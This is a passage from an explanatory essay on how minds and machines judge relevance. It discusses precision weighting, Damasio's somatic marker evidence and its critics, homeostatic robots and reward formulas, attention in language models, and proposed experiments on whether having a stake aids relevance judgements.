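where x₁ and x₂ are the signals and π₁ and π₂ are their precisions. Suppose a departure board says that the train leaves at 23:10, with a typical error of one minute, and a stranger says 23:40, with a typical error of ten minutes. Their precisions are 1 and 0.01. In minutes after 23:00, the estimate is (1 × 10 + 0.01 × 40) / 1.01 = 10.3, so the stranger's answer hardly counts. The system doesn't have to put it on a list of things to ignore, because its low weight is enough.

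The weights also have to change with the situation. Someone who concentrates on one source may miss an alarm, but someone who attends to everything will get nothing done. *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, introduces the 2022 paper as proposing that such trade-offs are central to how people ignore things intelligently.

However, a reliable signal can be irrelevant. A plaque in the station might accurately give the year the line opened, but the passenger has no use for it. Precision therefore has to concern something that matters to the task. Jaeger and colleagues make a related objection, although Vervaeke co-wrote both papers. They say that assigning the weights presupposes goals, and that the account doesn't explain where those goals come from. They want to give the account a biological basis rather than replace it.

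Other critics are more sceptical. *Framing the predictive mind* agrees with much of this work but doubts that a strictly Bayesian approach, which treats thinking as updating probabilities, is as suitable as its supporters claim. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines active inference, a version of the theory in which the brain also acts to make its predictions come true. It concludes that active inference, like every other framework in cognitive science so far, has failed to solve the problem of relevance. If that is right, the theories based on life and need haven't solved it either.

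Emotion raises a more specific difficulty because it can direct attention in ways that precision alone doesn't explain. Ransom et al. (2020) point out that things associated with reward or punishment can capture people's attention even when people expect the signal to be unreliable. Someone afraid of snakes may look twice at a vague shape in the grass, even though it's a poor source of information, because it would matter if it were a snake.

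Some theorists think that predictive processing can include bodily needs without a separate mechanism for them. Hutchinson and Barrett (2019) describe a brain that filters information without specifically assessing whether each thing is relevant to the self. When its predictions fail, the brain determines whether to spend energy on acting or learning. Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, likewise grounds predictive processing in homeostasis, the process that keeps the body's internal conditions within healthy limits. On these views, having something at stake could affect human judgements of relevance through all of the brain's predictions, even though no particular part of the brain is dedicated to assessing what matters to the self.

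### Patients who couldn't decide

The best-known evidence that emotion guides people's judgements of relevance comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One, whom he called Elliot, had been operated on for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and in the laboratory he could think of several solutions to a social problem and predict their consequences. But he couldn't manage his time at work, lost his job and made ruinous financial decisions. He also described his misfortunes with little sign of emotion.

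Another patient spent nearly half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment. He considered his other engagements, the likely weather and almost anything else that could bear on the choice. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the patient simply agreed. He had behaved like Dennett's third robot, except that he was considering reasons rather than listing irrelevant facts.

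Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. According to this, people learn to associate options with bodily feelings, which then steer them away from bad choices before they have worked through all the consequences. His group tested the idea with a card game in which players choose from four decks:

| Decks | Gain per card | Total losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
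|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with this kind of frontal damage kept returning to A and B. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) also measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before choosing a risky card, and this apparently started before they could explain which decks were bad. The patients showed no such response.

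Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned this interpretation. They asked players more detailed questions and found that players generally knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. The bodily response might therefore follow from this knowledge.

Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks begin with several gains, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When they rearranged the cards so that losses came earlier, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients struggled with the original game because they had trouble reversing a preference. North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people whose spinal injuries had cut off much of the feedback from their bodies, and found no impairment. But some bodily signals reach the brain by other routes, and the hypothesis also allows the brain to simulate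 a bodily response.

Even on Damasio's interpretation, the patients don't clearly support the claim that judging relevance requires something at stake. They had a great deal to lose, and their decisions made their lives worse. They seemed to lack a signal connecting those stakes to their choices, so having a stake was not enough for them to make good decisions. The evidence doesn't show that such a signal must be a feeling, and a machine might have some other signal that does the same job.

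Elliot's test results also suggest that one part of judging relevance can fail while another still works. He could recognise considerations that bore on a problem but couldn't settle which should decide it. A chatbot that only had to judge whether a reply answered a question might therefore depend less on anything like emotion than a person planning a whole day would.

### Machines that have to look after themselves

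In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed giving machines something closer to a stake. They suggested building robots from soft materials with many sensors, so that the robots would be easy to damage and could detect the damage. Such a robot would have to regulate its own condition to keep working. Man and Damasio hoped this would give it an equivalent of feeling and make events meaningful to the robot itself.

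Part of the idea is easy to express as a reward. In a simple version of homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2014, the system has a preferred level for some internal quantity:

drive = (preferred level − current level)²,

reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose a robot is designed to keep its battery at 80%, and its drive is the square of the gap between that level and the current charge. At 30% charge, adding 20 points reduces the drive from 2,500 to 900, for a reward of 1,600. At 60%, the same 20 points bring a reward of only 400. A charger is therefore more relevant to the robot when its battery is low. An ordinary program can compute this kind of relevance, which depends on the system's condition, although an engineer still chose the preferred level.

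Man and Damasio wanted failure to affect the machinery that does a robot's thinking, not just to be recorded as a number, as a low battery is in LeCun's intrinsic cost. Man, Damasio and Neven tested a version of this in *Need is All You Need* (2022) with a neural network that classified pictures of digits or clothes. What the network perceived could help or harm it by changing its learning rate, which determines how strongly it adjusts its weights. Recognising the pictures correctly helped it regulate its own condition.

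The researchers then changed which labels went with which pictures, so the networks had to unlearn what they knew. The self-regulating networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This shows that vulnerability doesn't have to make a system worse at learning and can sometimes help it learn.

But the experiment is only indirect evidence about relevance. The network sorted pictures into categories and didn't have to work out which facts were relevant to a problem. Its advantage could also have come from changing the learning rate at the right times, which an engineer might arrange without making the network vulnerable. The experiment was also a simulation with no soft body, so it didn't test whether a robot that could really be damaged would find anything meaningful.

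### Relevance without a known stake

As far as anyone knows, language models can pick out relevant information without having to look after themselves. Attention is one mechanism that helps them do this. As the network processes a token, it computes a score for each token in the text so far, then converts the scores into weights with the same formula that turns next-token scores into probabilities.

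Suppose a text includes a departure time, the year the line opened and the word "coal", and these get scores of 4, 1 and 0 when the model answers a question about the last train. If each item is one token, the weights are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so information from the departure time counts for much more than the rest. A real model makes many such comparisons in parallel, and a high weight in one of them doesn't by itself prove that the token affected the answer.

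*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes how training can produce this kind of selectivity. A network starts with small and similar weights, as if every token mattered about equally. Training changes the weights until only the irrelevant circumstances have weights near zero. The network can also learn that some circumstances matter only in combination. For example, a goods train at 02:00 is relevant if the question is about the last train and a track worker is asking. In this account, though, a circumstance is relevant if it makes a difference to the next token, which doesn't always mean that it makes a difference to the user.

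This mechanism avoids the third robot's problem. The model ignores irrelevant tokens without having to prove that they are irrelevant, and the number of comparisons depends only on the length of the text. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports a similar observation by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars that the original frame problem arose in systems that relied entirely on formal logic. Language models don't reason that way unless their task calls for it.

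*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 models on a version of the problem. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which of ten facts about the city could affect the route. The facts include a broken-down car, flowers in a park and delays at the railway station. The task then adds that the path near a café is closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum. The café and the train delays, which might not have mattered at first, are now relevant.

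Each model tried the task five times and could score up to 60 points per attempt on criteria such as selecting information and adapting to the changes. Several commercial models consistently scored highly, while the results for models with public weights varied. But the prompt described a whole city in only ten sentences, so the models didn't have to find the few facts that mattered among countless others. There was also no map, so nobody could check whether a suggested route would reach the library.

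### Borrowed relevance

People do much of the same filtering whenever they write. An author who describes how to rescue a battery from a room with a bomb will mention where the bomb is and leave out the colour of the walls. A model trained on many such texts can learn what people treat as relevant. Users help further when they describe their situation in a prompt, because they usually mention what they think is important.

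Language models may therefore rely on relevance judgements made by beings that have something at stake. This would support the claim that judgements of relevance ultimately come from such beings, but not the claim that the system making the judgement must have a stake itself. People also rely on others' judgements. For example, a new station clerk who has never missed a last train can learn from colleagues which questions are urgent.

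However, a system that borrows its sense of what usually matters will predictably make mistakes where something else matters. One example may be the model that picked up a useless key, perhaps because keys usually help in games. The island agents are evidence on the other side, because they learned from the results of their actions as well as from text.

A better test would not describe the situation in sentences that people had chosen. Researchers could put systems in a simulated station with thousands of sensor readings and no labels showing which were important. They could then invent a rule that nobody would expect from ordinary text, such as that trains leave only while a lamp on a distant building is blue. A system that relied on relevance borrowed from people would presumably check the clock and ignore the lamp. If a system instead learned about the lamp from the results of its choices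 and still succeeded after the rule changed, it would be doing more than repeating human habits.

Dennett's discussion of the midnight snack suggests how to score the test. He says we judge an agent's intelligence by asking whether it would have acted differently if, say, the turkey had been poisoned. Researchers could similarly change one sensor reading at a time and see whether a system changed its decision when it should and kept it when the change was irrelevant. With a time limit, systems that succeed only by checking everything would fail.

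To find out whether a stake helps, the researchers would need to separate it from feedback. A self-regulating robot has something to lose, but it also gets information about how its actions turned out. They could compare three otherwise similar systems:

| System | Finds out how its choices turned out | Its own condition depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | no |
| Informed | yes | no |
| Vulnerable | yes | yes |

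If the informed and vulnerable systems did equally well, the benefit would come from feedback, not a stake. If the vulnerable system did better with the same information, that would be evidence that a stake helps, but not that judging relevance requires one. The researchers should also test the systems on someone else's needs, because a robot that had become very good at noticing threats to its own battery might be no better than the others at realising that a passenger needs to leave for the platform now.
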